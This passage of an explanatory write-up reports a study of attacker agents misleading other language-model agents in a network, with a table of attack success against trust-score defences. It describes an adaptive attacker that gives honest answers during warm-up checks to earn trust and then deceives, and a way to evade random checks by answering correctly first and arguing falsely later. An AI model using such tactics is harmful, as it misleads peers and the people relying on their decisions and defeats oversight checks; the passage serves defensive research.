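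They tested these on all six models except Gemini 3 Flash, using a very stubborn and persuasive attacker. A fixed attacker gave wrong answers throughout. An adaptive attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, answered those correctly, and then began attacking. The table shows attack success averaged over the three network positions and both datasets.

| Model | Fixed attacker, no trust scores | Fixed, random checks | Fixed, warm-up | Adaptive, warm-up | Adaptive, both |
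|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Ten warm-up questions reduced the fixed attacker's success rate against every model. Random checks alone reduced it for four of the five models but raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax. Abedini and colleagues write that attack success fell for all the models they tested, which doesn't match the MiniMax result.

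The adaptive attacker exploited the warm-up by giving honest advice to earn trust, then misleading the models. The section on abusing trust describes the same tactic, which was easier here because the trust score could no longer fall. GPT-OSS-120B had been the hardest model to mislead without trust scores, at 0.09, but became the easiest with them, at 0.95. The other four models also did far worse than with no trust scores.

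The number in the prompt also seems to have worked differently from a weight in a formula. Suppose the attacker got all ten warm-up questions right and each honest agent got eight. In a complete network of six, every honest agent would see the attacker with a score of 1 and four honest peers with a combined score of 2.56. If those peers started with the right answer, a weighted vote would reject the attacker's answer. The attacker would outweigh them only if they had each got fewer than half of the warm-up questions right.

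Yet GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.95 means attack success in the complete network was at least 0.85, even if the attacker succeeded every time in both star positions. The agents may simply have followed the peer with the highest score. If so, having a program add up the votes would be safer.

Random checks after the warm-up undid much of the damage, cutting attack success to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.08 for Qwen3-235B. But only Qwen and Ministral did better than they had against a fixed attacker without trust scores, while GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax still did worse.

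The adaptive attack is a worst case, because an attacker normally wouldn't know which questions belong to the warm-up. The defence relies on known-answer checks and a central owner whom everyone trusts, which an open network of different companies' agents may not have. Abedini and colleagues also point out that an attacker might care only about particular decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover.

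An attacker could also get past the random checks because the owner scores only an agent's first answer, before the discussion begins. The attacker could answer correctly at first, keep a perfect score, and then argue for a wrong answer in later rounds. To catch this, the owner would also have to check what the agent tells its peers.
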